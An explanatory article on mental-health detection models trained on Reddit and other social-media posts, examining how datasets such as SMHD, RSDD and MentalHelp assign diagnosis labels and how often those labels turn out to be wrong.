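# Mental-health language models trained on unverified Reddit posts: where the data come from and what that does to the models

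## What are these models, and what would a verified diagnosis be?

Since 2013, computer scientists have been training software to judge from people's social media posts whether they are depressed, suicidal or otherwise mentally ill. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 such studies published up to 2018. About half dealt with depression; 30 used Twitter and 13 used Reddit. Clinicians and psychologists often helped label the data, but few studies used diagnoses based on an examination of the person who wrote the posts. One study took its diagnoses from health records, and at least one other used clinical interviews. Most of the rest used a substitute for a diagnosis: activity in a certain forum, a sentence such as "I was diagnosed with depression", the opinion of someone who had read the posts, or a questionnaire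 score.

### What the software does

A language model is a computer program that predicts words. During training, the program predicts a hidden or upcoming word, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the program's internal numbers to make similar predictions slightly better. After a huge number of these adjustments, the numbers encode a lot about which words go together, including how people write when they are miserable.

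Reddit text can enter a model during pretraining, which needs no labels. The model trains on posts from a depression forum alongside recipes and news reports, and nobody has made any claim about the posters' health. Some teams have also pretrained models specifically on mental-health forums, and MentalBERT is one example.

Reddit text can also serve as labelled examples in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that follows pretraining. Developers give the model inputs paired with the outputs they want, such as a reply for a chatbot or a category like "depressed" or "not depressed" for a classifier. Somebody has to supply that category for every example. In a typical case, *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) took comments from nine forums, including r/depression, r/bipolar and r/schizophrenia, looked for users who disclosed their own mental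 health status, and used comments from forums such as r/travel, r/sports and r/politics for comparison. A model fine-tuned on this data learns to distinguish the two sets of text, which may not amount to detecting an illness.

Many of the older classifiers are not language models. The most common method among the 75 studies was the support vector machine, a simpler statistical technique that uses features such as word counts. The labels matter just as much for these classifiers as they do for language models.

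### Why Reddit

Reddit is a discussion site made up of topic forums called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/". People write under pseudonyms. Posts can run to many paragraphs, whereas tweets were limited to 140 or 280 characters for most of Twitter's history. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, reports an audience of 130.3 million people a day.

Third parties have copied much of this text into archives that anyone can search in bulk. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026), a study of how Reddit users talk about AI in mental health, used one of these archives, Arctic Shift, to collect 4.7 million submissions covering less than three years. They came from 47 mental-health subreddits, some with fewer than 10,000 members and some with over a million. Clinical datasets are much smaller. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur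 and colleagues, 2026) found 45 free-text mental-health datasets from outside social media, published between 2004 and 2025. Most of those built on clinical interviews hold a few hundred records or fewer. Ethics reviews, annotator training and repeated requests for permission make each dataset slow to produce, and the shortage is part of the reason researchers turned to social media.

The other attraction of these posts is their candour. *Social Media for Mental Health* (Kamarudin, Beigi and colleagues, 2025) points out that people with a stigmatised condition may find it easier to write to strangers than to talk to those around them. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* (Owen, 2024) describes an early Facebook study that followed up students whose status updates mentioned symptoms of depression. They were more than twice as likely as others to be at risk of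 depression, and were reluctant to seek help in person. Such findings raise the hope that posts might reveal people whom no clinician ever sees.

That hope is hard to test, because someone who has never seen a clinician has no medical record to check the model's prediction against. A researcher would have to arrange an examination. Puspo and colleagues note that online posts may reflect only people who are willing to discuss their mental health openly.

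### How a clinician reaches a diagnosis

These models most often target depression, which American clinicians and most researchers define by the DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. A major depressive episode requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, and they must mark a change from how the person functioned before. The nine are depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, changes in appetite or weight, disturbed sleep, agitation or slowing, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and thoughts of death or suicide. At least one of the five must be depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure, and most must be present nearly every day.

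For a diagnosis, the symptoms must also cause clinically significant distress or impairment, and they must not be the direct effect of a drug, a medication or another illness. *Depression*, a public guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, gives thyroid disorders as an example of an illness that can look like depression and that a provider can rule out with a physical exam, an interview and lab tests. The clinician must also ask about past episodes of mania, because a person who has had one may have bipolar disorder instead.

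For research, the reference standard is a semi-structured interview, in which a trained interviewer works through set questions but is free to probe. The best known is the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5, or SCID. According to the *User's Guide for the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5 Disorders, Research Version* (Williams and colleagues, 2015), the interviewer rates each criterion as absent, subthreshold or threshold, or marks the information as inadequate. Someone who has been depressed for ten days rates as subthreshold, because the rule is two weeks. If a patient opens by saying that they have been very depressed for a couple of months, the interviewer must still ask whether there were two weeks in which the low mood lasted most of the day, nearly every day.

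The interviewer should also consult referral notes, medical records and the observations of family and friends, and may gently challenge the patient where the accounts differ. The whole assessment usually takes 60 to 120 minutes. The Reddit Self-reported Depression Diagnosis dataset (RSDD) contains 9,210 users whom its makers labelled as depressed. Interviewing them for an hour each would take one full-time clinician about five years.

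A verified diagnosis can be wrong. The DSM-5 does not define how much impairment counts as "clinically significant", so First and colleagues leave that to the interviewer's judgment. Columbia Psychiatry, where the SCID originated, sets no minimum degree for interviewers and considers clinical experience more important. Two competent interviewers can disagree about a borderline case, but both will have asked the person about impairment.

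The PHQ-9, a questionnaire that patients fill in themselves, is shorter than the interview and gives weaker evidence of depression, though stronger evidence than a forum post. It has one question for each of the nine symptoms, scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day") over the past two weeks, for a total of 0 to 27. The usual cutoff is 10. Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, cite a pooled analysis in which this cutoff identified 85% of people whom an interview found to be depressed and correctly ruled out 85% of those whom it did not. They explain that a high score is not a diagnosis, because the questionnaire cannot distinguish symptoms of major depression from those of another condition, and because designers of screening tools deliberately set the threshold low to miss few cases. Researchers who report the share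 of people above the cutoff as the rate of depression can overstate the true rate two- to threefold.

### One post, and what a clinician would still have to ask

Here is an invented post from r/depression:

> Can't sleep, can't eat, cried at work again today. I feel worthless and I don't care about anything any more. I was diagnosed with depression in college. Does it ever get better?

A reader using the DSM-5 could find five symptoms of depression in the post: low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, poor appetite and worthlessness. Every common labelling method would label its author as depressed, because the post is in a depression forum, contains a sentence the methods search for and sounds despairing.

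A clinician would ask whether the symptoms have lasted four days or four months, whether they are there nearly every day, and whether something terrible happened this week. The author still goes to work, so the clinician would also ask how badly the symptoms are interfering, and with what. Other questions would cover drinking, new medication, and any stretch of needing almost no sleep and feeling unstoppable. The clinician would want to know who made the college diagnosis, after what kind of examination, and whether the author recovered, since the author may have been ill at nineteen, well for a decade, and be going through a divorce now. Most urgently, the clinician would ask about suicide, which the post does not mention.

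The label may well be correct, but the post cannot establish whether its author is depressed. A dataset that records "depressed" therefore presents an unverified label as fact.

### How to read the scores

Researchers usually report how well a model does with a handful of statistics. Suppose a model examines 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the condition:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
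|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Model does not flag | 30 | 850 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision, which medicine calls positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 70 of 120, or 58%. Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.64. It falls sharply if either one is low, so a model cannot get a high F1 by flagging everybody.

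Plain accuracy is much less informative. The model is right about 920 people in 1,000, but a model that flagged nobody would be right about 900. Reddit data have the same problem. According to *Survey and Experiments on Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* (2025), only 7.9% of the entries in RSDD carry the depressed label, so a program that flagged no entries would be 92.1% accurate.

Most classifiers output a score, and developers choose the cutoff afterwards. AUC ignores the cutoff and measures how well the scores rank ill people above well people. Suppose three ill people score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two well people score 0.5 and 0.2. In five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one well person, the ill person scores higher, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5.

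Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of judgments, most often two annotators labelling the same posts. The rows and columns of the table can stand for two annotators, who agree on 92% of people. If one flagged 12% of people at random and the other 10%, they would agree on 80.4%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (0.92 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.59.

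Precision depends on how common the condition is. If the same model, with the same error rates, examined 1,000 people of whom only 10 were ill, it would flag 7 of them along with 55 well people, and precision would drop from 58% to 11%. Chancellor and De Choudhury found that the studies they reviewed very rarely reported predictive value. The table's columns are also meant to show who is actually ill, but in most of this research they contain proxy labels. An F1 of 0.9 then means that the model agrees closely with the labels, and it doesn't measure how often the labels are right.

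### From poster to user

An invented post can affect someone's care only after an archive stores it, researchers label it and add it to a dataset, developers train a model on that dataset, and someone uses the model.

Information can be lost at each step between the poster and the label. The poster leaves out most of their life. The archive keeps the words and the time of posting, but not what happened afterwards, such as a phone call with a sister. Researchers then filter the posts. *Like a Therapist, But Not* reasonably dropped deleted posts, duplicates and the shortest tenth, which cut 4.7 million submissions to 3.5 million. Finally, the label reduces whatever information is left to one word.

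Papers can misreport basic facts about a dataset once it circulates. The 2025 survey that gives RSDD's 7.9% figure describes the dataset as 116,484 tweets. They are Reddit users, 9,210 with a self-stated diagnosis and 107,274 controls, as Owen's review makes clear. *MindSET* (2025), which presents a large new Reddit dataset, calls Pushshift Reddit's official API (the site's own channel for supplying data to other programs), but Pushshift was an independent archive. These errors are small, but they concern where the data came from, and later researchers rely on such descriptions. Chancellor and De Choudhury noticed that studies reusing an existing dataset often assumed its labels were good.

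The model then reduces all of this to numbers, and the user may see only "depression: 0.87". Nobody can tell from this output whether "depression" was defined by an interview, a questionnaire or a subreddit.

### What people want the models for

How much this matters depends on how the model is used. In screening, a model picks out people for follow-up from among those who have not asked for help. Few of the people screened will be ill, so precision is the weak point, and only a test against verified diagnoses in that same population can show whether it is tolerable. In triage, people have already come forward and the model sets the order in which they are seen, so the ranking matters more than the cutoff, and the dangerous error is putting a seriously ill person at the bottom of the list.

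A platform that wants to find posts suggesting immediate danger, as Facebook has done in its suicide prevention work, needs labels based on a judgment about each post, not a diagnosis of its author. Careful human readers can supply those labels. Problems start when a model built to classify posts is used to classify people. Of the 75 studies in Chancellor and De Choudhury's review, 25 classified posts and used the results as a proxy for the mental state of the account's owner.

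Public health officials tracking whether depression is rising in a region can tolerate many individual mistakes if the error rate is known and constant. Even the PHQ-9 does not clearly meet this condition. In the American health survey that Köse and colleagues analysed, 788 of 8,301 adults (about 9.5%) scored 10 or more. If the questionnaire wrongly flagged 15% of people without depression, as the pooled studies imply, about 15% of adults would have scored that high even if none were depressed. Its error rate in the general population must therefore differ from the one in the diagnostic studies. After correcting for this as best they could, Köse and colleagues reached a central estimate of around 4%, with a range from 0% to 15%. Much less is known about the errors of models trained on Reddit posts.

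Support chat is the hardest use to evaluate with an F1 score. *MHINDR* (2025) describes a system that uses Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model from Meta, to produce DSM-5-based summaries and recommendations for individual users from posts and comments on r/mentalhealth and r/depression. A recommendation can be harmful or harmless whether or not the person's diagnosis is correct, so finding out which it is requires a study of the people who receive the advice.

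## How does a Reddit post get a diagnosis label?

Researchers have four common ways to label a post like the invented one about the college diagnosis as "depressed" for training. They can use the forum where it appeared (an affiliation label), a sentence in it that mentions a diagnosis (a self-report label), a human reader's judgment, or another model's output. A classifier also needs examples of people who are not ill, and Chancellor and De Choudhury found that researchers often chose this control group using a different procedure from the one they used for the ill group.

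### Going by the forum

The easiest way to label a post is by the forum it appeared in. The bipolar dataset in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* uses a year of posts from r/bipolar as positive examples, on the grounds that the forum is for people living with the disorder. The negative examples come from other mental-health forums, such as r/depression and r/socialanxiety, and from unrelated ones such as r/geopolitics. The researchers used self-identification patterns to find users who said they were bipolar, and dropped people who had posted in both bipolar and non-bipolar forums. This left about 23,000 bipolar posts and 26,000 others.

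Dropping the people who appear in both groups removes some of the bipolar patients whom clinicians find hard to diagnose, because r/depression is on the non-bipolar side. For example, someone who posted there for three years before a psychiatrist recognised their mania, and then moved to r/bipolar, would be dropped.

The suite's other three datasets are labeled in similar ways. One contains 37,821 posts from r/SuicideWatch and from communities not devoted to suicide. Another has 144,000 posts labeled "mental disorder" or "control". The last has 105,000 posts divided equally among six disorders and a control class. In that dataset, a post in r/Schizophrenia starts out as a potential example of schizophrenia only because it appeared there.

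Two annotators then checked a sample of 756 to 1,050 posts from each dataset, at most about 2% of the total, using very short rules. A post counted as bipolar if it had signs of extreme mood fluctuation, such as impulsivity, depressive spirals or rapid shifts in energy, whereas a clinician would want a history of mania, with dates. A post counted as suicidal if it contained an overt intention, past attempts or concrete planning, and as non-suicidal if it was casual conversation or discussed a public matter such as a celebrity's suicide. A post by someone who feels hopeless and wishes not to wake up tomorrow fits neither description well.

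The paper reports kappas above 0.8 throughout and concludes that the labels are trustworthy. It gives two kappas for each dataset, but two annotators can have only one kappa between them, so each figure probably measures one annotator's agreement with the dataset's own label. Either way, the figures show that people can tell from the text which group a post belongs to. The annotators could not know whether the post's author had the disorder.

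### Going by a sentence about a diagnosis

A self-report label is based on what people said about themselves, which is better evidence than their choice of forum. Early studies of Twitter users relied on surveys, but Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues (2018) explain that the cost and bias of surveys led researchers to search for diagnosis statements instead. In 2014, one team used such statements to find about 1,200 Twitter users with one of four conditions. Cohan and colleagues' dataset, SMHD (Self-reported Mental Health Diagnoses), applies the idea to Reddit on a much larger scale. Later researchers copied much of its construction, so this section describes it step by step.

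Cohan and colleagues searched all posts from January 2006 to December 2017 in a public Reddit archive, using patterns with two parts. The first part matches a statement of having been diagnosed, such as "I was officially diagnosed with". The second is a list of names for each condition. They took these names from headings in the DSM-5 and added synonyms, abbreviations, misspellings and slang, drawing partly on the search terms that led Yahoo users to medical pages on Wikipedia. They then removed ambiguous terms by hand, such as "add", which can mean attention deficit disorder but is usually a verb.

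The team put a person in the group for a condition if its name appeared within 40 characters of the diagnosis phrase. They chose 40 after testing different distances on posts they had labelled by hand. A wider window catches more real statements but also more false matches. In one of their examples, someone wrote that a doctor had diagnosed them with depression and that they also had an anxiety problem, which can produce a match for anxiety although no doctor had diagnosed it. About 96% of the matches the team sampled did contain a claim to a diagnosis, but nobody could check whether the claims were true.

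Further patterns removed people who had written things like "I was never clinically diagnosed". The team also required each person to have at least 50 posts on topics other than mental health, which left 36,948 people.

The search matches the invented author's phrase "diagnosed with depression". The words "in college" make no difference, because the method labels a person, not a period of that person's life. If the author had been on Reddit since school, posts from before the first episode and from a healthy decade afterwards would all carry the label "depression".

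Cohan and colleagues then deleted the posts that had given users their labels, along with everything else diagnosed users had posted in mental-health subreddits and any posts elsewhere that named a condition or used terms such as "diagnosis" or "suffering from". Otherwise, a classifier could have scored well just by detecting that one group talks about mental illness, and they wanted to study how people with these conditions write about other subjects. A diagnosed user's training text might therefore be sixty comments on cycling and local politics. This makes the test harder than separating r/depression from r/travel, but it also removes the posts a clinician would most want to read, in which people describe their symptoms. The team could not guarantee that it had caught every relevant term or forum.

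Control users needed at least 50 posts, none of them in a mental-health subreddit and none containing the excluded terms. Each control also had to share at least one subreddit with the matched diagnosed user and have between half and twice as many posts. The terms were excluded because diagnosed users were more likely to write words such as "depressed" in almost any forum, including r/politics. But this exclusion shrank the pool so much that only 20,406 diagnosed users got the intended nine or more controls. They and their 335,952 controls make up the main dataset, and the other 16,542 diagnosed users went into a secondary release.

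Nobody knows how many of SMHD's 335,952 controls are well. Bucur, Moldovan and colleagues (2025) note in *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* that people in control groups like this one may have a diagnosis they do not mention. The rule also excludes healthy people who once wrote that a film was depressing, so the controls are an unusual group even if all of them are well.

Across both releases, 14,139 people reported depression, 10,098 ADHD, 8,783 anxiety and 6,434 bipolar disorder. The other five conditions are autism, post-traumatic stress disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, schizophrenia and eating disorders (only 598 people). More than a quarter of the diagnosed users reported more than one condition. A Twitter dataset built in 2015 by the same general method had 393 people with depression and 172 with schizophrenia, compared with 1,331 with schizophrenia in SMHD.

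SMHD extends a method that Yates, Cohan and Goharian (2017) used for depression alone in *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*. They too removed posts about mental health from their dataset, RSDD, and matched each diagnosed user with controls. eRisk, a series of competitions in detecting illness early from people's posts, began with a smaller collection, which Losada and Crestani built and describe in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*. It holds 892 users, 137 of whom had explicitly declared a diagnosis of depression, according to CiTIUS, the Spanish research centre that distributes it. Some later eRisk collections have better labels but far fewer people. Bucur and colleagues list three, from 2019 to 2021, with 20, 90 and 170 users who filled in the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire.

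Researchers still use SMHD's method to build datasets. *MindSET*, released in November 2025, covers posts from January 2018 to September 2024. To be labeled as diagnosed, a person had to have posted in a mental-health subreddit as well as claimed a diagnosis. The team searched for seven of SMHD's nine conditions, leaving out schizophrenia and eating disorders. They then removed the mental-health content and looked for matching controls, but to find even four or five per diagnosed user, they had to lower the minimum number of posts from 50 to 35. The diagnosed groups account for over 13 million posts. With no clinical records to compare against, the team treated the self-reports as "gold labels", the field's term for the answers a model is supposed to match.

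Researchers can also describe the same labels in different ways. The SMHD paper refers to people who claimed to have been diagnosed. *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders* (Anikejeva and Sirts, 2026) uses the SMHD data to compare how often different groups write in ways that suggest distorted thinking, such as seeing everything in black and white. Its method flagged 44.5% of posts by the "Clinical Group" and 28.5% of posts by the controls. The abstract makes clear that the Clinical Group consists of SMHD's self-reporters, but someone who went straight to the results would assume that they were patients. Elsewhere the paper calls the same people "self-diagnosed", which would mean that no clinician had been involved.

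### Going by a reader's judgment

In human annotation, someone reads a post, usually with no other information about its author, and assigns it a category. The annotator may be a psychologist, a graduate student, a computer scientist on the project, or a crowd worker paid through a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why* (2024), annotators are usually crowd workers who get brief training from a mental health professional, or sometimes only written instructions.

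The categories vary. Some projects label only whether a post shows depression. Others grade its severity, for example as minimal, mild, moderate or severe, and an annotator grading the invented post would have to guess how badly the symptoms interfere with the author's life. Bucur and colleagues observe that researchers have recently been moving from yes-or-no labels to lists of symptoms. This is an improvement, because a reader can at least check that a sentence mentions poor sleep.

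PRIMATE contains about 2,000 Reddit posts that crowd workers marked for the symptoms in the PHQ-9 and professionals later verified, although a 2024 case study found reason to doubt the crowd workers' marks. For *ReDSM5* (2025), a licensed psychologist read Reddit posts sentence by sentence and marked the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression. Its makers want professionals to keep doing this work, even though it is slow, and advise against expanding the dataset by semi-automated means. But even a psychologist usually cannot tell from a sentence about fatigue how many days the fatigue lasted.

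Human readers also check labels from the other methods, which Chancellor and De Choudhury found to be a popular second step. A reader might confirm, for instance, that "I was diagnosed with depression" is a serious statement about the writer and not a joke or a quotation.

### Handing the reading to a model

Labeling posts by hand is slow. *MentalHelp* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2024) cites a project that collected more than 500,000 Reddit posts and annotated 785 of them. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues instead used models to label 14,097,946 posts.

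They first merged eleven existing datasets, with 163,839 examples from Reddit, Twitter, blogs and text messages. They replaced the datasets' various labels for depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress, suicidal thoughts and stress with YES for any mental disorder and NO for the rest. They trained several models on the merged data and kept the three that best reproduced its labels: flan-T5, a general language model, and Disor-BERT and Mental-BERT, two models adapted to text about mental health. Then they collected posts from a hand-picked list of subreddits about depression, suicide and other mental health problems. Each model gave every post a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the post was to show symptoms. A post got the label YES if its three scores averaged at least 0.5.

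Averaging the three models' scores can hide sharp disagreement. In one post printed by Raihan and colleagues, somebody wrote that they wanted to disappear and felt like a burden, but that they were not in danger. The models scored it 0.997, 0.003 and 0.882, which average to 0.627, so the label is YES. Another poster had not expected to live to see 2020. Mental-BERT scored that post 0.995 and the other two models scored it below 0.05, so the label is NO.

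The dataset includes these averages so that users can discard doubtful cases. About 7.5 million posts have an average above 0.9 or below 0.1, and the team considers these high quality. But the three models all learned from the same merged labels, so they may agree because they all learned the same mistake. The merged labels also came from the other methods. At least one of the eleven datasets, which separates depression from suicidal thinking, took its labels from subreddits, according to a list compiled by Bucur and colleagues. The controls are odd too, because a NO is a post in a mental-health forum that the models gave a low score.

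Since 2024, researchers have increasingly prompted a large language model to do the labelling. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026), a systematic review, lists this as a labelling method alongside self-disclosure, with the model guided by tools like the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, collected posts containing certain keywords from Bluesky, a smaller rival of Twitter. They had Meta's Llama-3-8B label 8,346 posts for suicidal thoughts and 9,988 for disclosures of mental distress. Two annotators without clinical training then checked a few hundred of these posts. Among the checked posts that the model had marked as disclosures of distress, they rejected more than seven in ten, but they agreed much more often with its labels for suicidal thoughts.

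Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MATCHA*, took more care than most to separate the kinds of evidence. They used Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, which has themed communities called Super-Topics. They found users who had posted in the communities for seven disorders and collected the posts on those users' timelines. They then used the language model Qwen3 to look for posts containing a medical diagnosis, a prescription, a direct disclosure or signs of hospital treatment. They labelled anyone with at least one such post an "Identified Positive". Everyone else stayed in the broader category of "Disorder-Related Users", which does not indicate a diagnosis.

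Only a minority of the people posting in each Super-Topic met the stricter test and counted as Identified Positives, from 8.9% for autism to 28.6% for generalised anxiety disorder. An affiliation label would have counted everyone who posted there as ill. Some of those who didn't meet the test surely have the disorder but never wrote about their treatment, and Weibo may differ from Reddit. Still, these are the best figures here on how many people in a disorder's forum give any explicit sign of having it.

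Three researchers read 200 posts without seeing Qwen3's answers and agreed with most of its positive labels. Jin and colleagues point out that this agreement measures how well the model followed their definition, and that an Identified Positive does not have a clinically verified diagnosis. Because autism and ADHD begin in childhood, the team accepted statements by family members for both, so writing labeled "autism" may be by the parent of an autistic child.

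### How common each method is

The table compares the main datasets. When a dataset uses self-report, the label applies to a person and covers everything the dataset keeps from that person.

| Dataset | Year | Size | Unit labelled | Method | Source of controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First eRisk collection | 2016 | 892 users | User | Self-report | 755 other users |
| RSDD | 2017 | 116,484 users | User | Self-report | Matched users with no mental-health posts |
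| SMHD | 2018 | 356,358 users | User | Self-report | Matched users with no mental-health posts |
| MentalHelp | 2024 | 14.1 million posts | Post | Average of three models | Low-scoring posts from the same forums |
| *MindSET* | 2025 | Over 13 million posts, plus controls | User | Self-report, among users of mental-health forums | Matched users with no mental-health posts |
| *A Benchmark Suite* | 2026 | Four sets of 37,821 to 144,000 posts | Post | Affiliation, mostly with self-identification | Posts from other subreddits |
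| Bluesky benchmark | 2026 | 8,346 and 9,988 posts | Post | Language model | Keyword-matched posts that the model marked negative |
| MATCHA | 2026 | 46,025 users, some counted more than once | User | Affiliation, then a language model's search for disclosures | Users found through everyday words such as "breakfast" |

Of the 75 studies up to 2018 that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, 27 used human judgment, 25 used affiliation, 17 used self-disclosure, 14 used screening questionnaires, 10 used keywords and 9 reused other people's labels. Many studies combined methods, so these counts total more than 75, but 33 studies did not check their first proxy. Only 29 made some attempt to confirm that their controls did not have the condition. The rest mostly relied on random users or on people who had not disclosed anything.

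A newer review by Bucur and colleagues, limited to depression and to data in English, found 59 new datasets published between 2019 and 2024. Self-disclosure was the most common labelling method, used in 20 datasets, followed by manual annotation in 18. At least nine more used participation in a subreddit or forum. Only six used questionnaires or medical records, three used automatic labelling and two used keywords. The two reviews count different things, so comparing them can't show whether any method is becoming more common, and the newer one predates most of the labelling by large language models. In both, researchers seldom asked the people concerned anything. The 59 datasets came from 310 papers on depression in social media, and most of the other papers reused existing data, so a single labelling decision can affect dozens of studies.

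Papers also tend not to define what they predict. Chancellor and De Choudhury found that none of the anxiety studies in their review explained what they meant by anxiety, although the word can refer to a family of disorders, a symptom of other disorders, a passing emotion or a personality trait. Researchers studying depression often implied major depressive disorder without saying so. SMHD is more explicit than most, since its creators tied each condition to a heading in the DSM-5. But for depression they chose the heading for all depressive disorders, so years of persistent low mood and a single severe episode get the same label. MentalHelp's labels are much less precise. Two of the eleven datasets it combines were about stress, which is not a disorder, and the merged data labels stress only as YES or NO.

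## How often are the labels wrong?

Nobody knows the overall error rate, because nobody has traced and interviewed a large sample of the people in these datasets. Instead, researchers have reread the posts, sometimes with a clinician's help, and counted the labels that the text doesn't support. Their estimates of the error rate range from about 4% to about 90%, mostly because the teams checked different things, so an average would mean very little.

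### People labelled ill who are not

A forum for patients also attracts their relatives, their doctors and people who are just curious. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) followed an earlier team's method and labelled 861 Twitter followers of a schizophrenia support organisation as people with schizophrenia. But the organisation also serves caregivers, and Ernala and colleagues point out that such a group probably includes clinicians and charities too.

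Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, had four specialists in suicide risk read the posts of 245 users of the Reddit forum r/SuicideWatch, which also welcomes people who are worried about somebody else. The specialists' combined judgment was that 36 of the users (15%) showed no evidence of risk. In a second dataset, four practising psychiatrists rated 500 users of 15 mental-health subreddits. *Survey and Experiments on Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* reports that 21.6% were rated "supportive" and 19.8% "indicator", a class that *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* (2021) describes as people who use at-risk language without active symptoms. Labelling all 500 users as suicidal would therefore be wrong for about two in five.

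Self-report labels fail in other ways, and the highest error rates come from Twitter. In *A Collaborative Approach to Identifying Social Media Markers of Schizophrenia*, Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues (2017) searched for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with psychosis" and found 15,504 users. A psychiatrist and another mental-health clinician checked a random sample of 671 users, reading each matching tweet with the ten before it and the ten after. They judged 146 disclosures genuine (22%) and 424 not genuine (63%), and could not decide about the other 101. The rejected tweets included a news headline about a prisoner in Texas, a "roses are red" joke, and a wish for schizophrenia as an escape from reality.

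Ernala and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, repeated the exercise two years later. Clinicians read 635 self-reports and judged 153 (24%) genuine, and the team used those 153 to train a model. If the other 482 split in the same proportions as those rejected in 2017, about 390 were noise and 90 were doubtful. In both studies the two clinicians agreed well on which disclosures were genuine and which were noise (kappa 0.81).

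This is hard to reconcile with SMHD, where about 96% of the Reddit matches did contain a claim to a diagnosis. The search terms explain part of the gap. Birnbaum and colleagues' list included "my schizophrenia" and "I think I have schizophrenia", and the second phrase matches posts by people who have diagnosed themselves. People also use "schizophrenia" loosely, as a joke about being in two minds. The checks differed too. The SMHD team checked whether a sentence claimed a diagnosis, while the clinicians decided whether they believed the claim, and neither method would detect a convincing lie.

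Yates and colleagues checked their labels more carefully than most when they built RSDD. Three lay readers looked at every matching post, and a user entered the depressed group only if at least two of them thought the person was claiming a diagnosis. The readers most often rejected hypotheticals ("if I was diagnosed"), denials, and quotations of other people. In *RSDD-Time*, MacAvaney, Desmet and colleagues (2018) reread a random 598 of the accepted statements and found that 25, about 4%, still did not report the author's own depression diagnosis.

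### People who have recovered

MacAvaney and colleagues also had their annotators judge whether each of the 598 statements described a present illness. The annotators judged the depression to be current or probably current in 318 statements (53%) and past or probably past in 55, and they couldn't tell in the other 225. They agreed only moderately (kappa 0.41), and they counted depression that medication had fully controlled as past.

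In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) studied the same problem over nine years on Twitter. They took a widely used 2015 dataset, in which experts had confirmed by hand that each depressed user's disclosure looked authentic, and collected newer tweets from 444 people in the depressed group and 172 controls. For each person and three-year period, they selected up to 30 tweets that most raised a classifier's estimate that the person was depressed. One of the two, a doctoral student in computer science, then read these tweets for DSM-5 symptoms and explicit mentions of living with depression.

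| Period | Depressed group, at least some evidence | Depressed group, strong evidence | Controls, at least some evidence | Controls, strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 164 of 215 (76%) | 136 (63%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 3 (4%) |
| 2015–2018 | 49 of 107 (46%) | 28 (26%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 2 (4%) |
| 2018–2021 | 31 of 79 (39%) | 16 (20%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 |

A disclosure therefore loses much of its value within a few years, but the depressed group still showed evidence three times as often as the controls at the end. The exact percentages are less reliable, because two other annotators, who were not clinicians either, reread a subsample and agreement was only fair to moderate (0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). Someone who no longer tweets about misery may have recovered, or may just have become more private. Harrigian and Dredze found few people who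 clearly described being in remission.

The classifiers' performance fell only slightly, from an AUC of 0.71 when they were trained and tested within the first period to 0.66 and 0.68 in the later two. If the models had been detecting current depression, their performance would probably have dropped much more when the evidence for it fell by half. Harrigian and Dredze suspect that the models were partly picking up lasting differences between people who disclose a diagnosis and everyone else.

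### Ill people in the control group

The controls in *Then and Now* were random Twitter users, matched to the depressed group only by inferred age and gender, and 3 of the 83 (about 4%) showed strong evidence of depression. The sample is tiny, but a random draw should contain about that share, since Köse and colleagues' central estimate of depression among American adults is also 4%.

Even a small error rate can mislabel many people in a large control group. If 3.6% of RSDD's 107,274 controls were depressed, that would be about 3,900 people, compared with 9,210 users in the depressed group. The true number may be lower, because RSDD's controls, unlike random Twitter users, had never used a mental-health term.

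*WPG-MoE* (2026) rechecked the labels of a social-media depression dataset and found a user marked as not having self-reported who had written of being diagnosed with depression two days earlier. It also found users marked as self-reporters whose remaining posts never mentioned depression, anxiety, medication or treatment.

### The right person with the wrong condition

When Cohan and colleagues checked 100 matches for each of SMHD's nine conditions, anxiety had the most errors, at 10. Most errors across the conditions came from a second illness mentioned close to the diagnosis phrase. *Understanding who uses Reddit*, a 2021 study of people who reported bipolar disorder, found the same kind of error in only 3 of 100 users whose statements its annotators checked. The study removed those three, but its full set had 19,685 users, and the same rate would mean nearly 600 more with this error.

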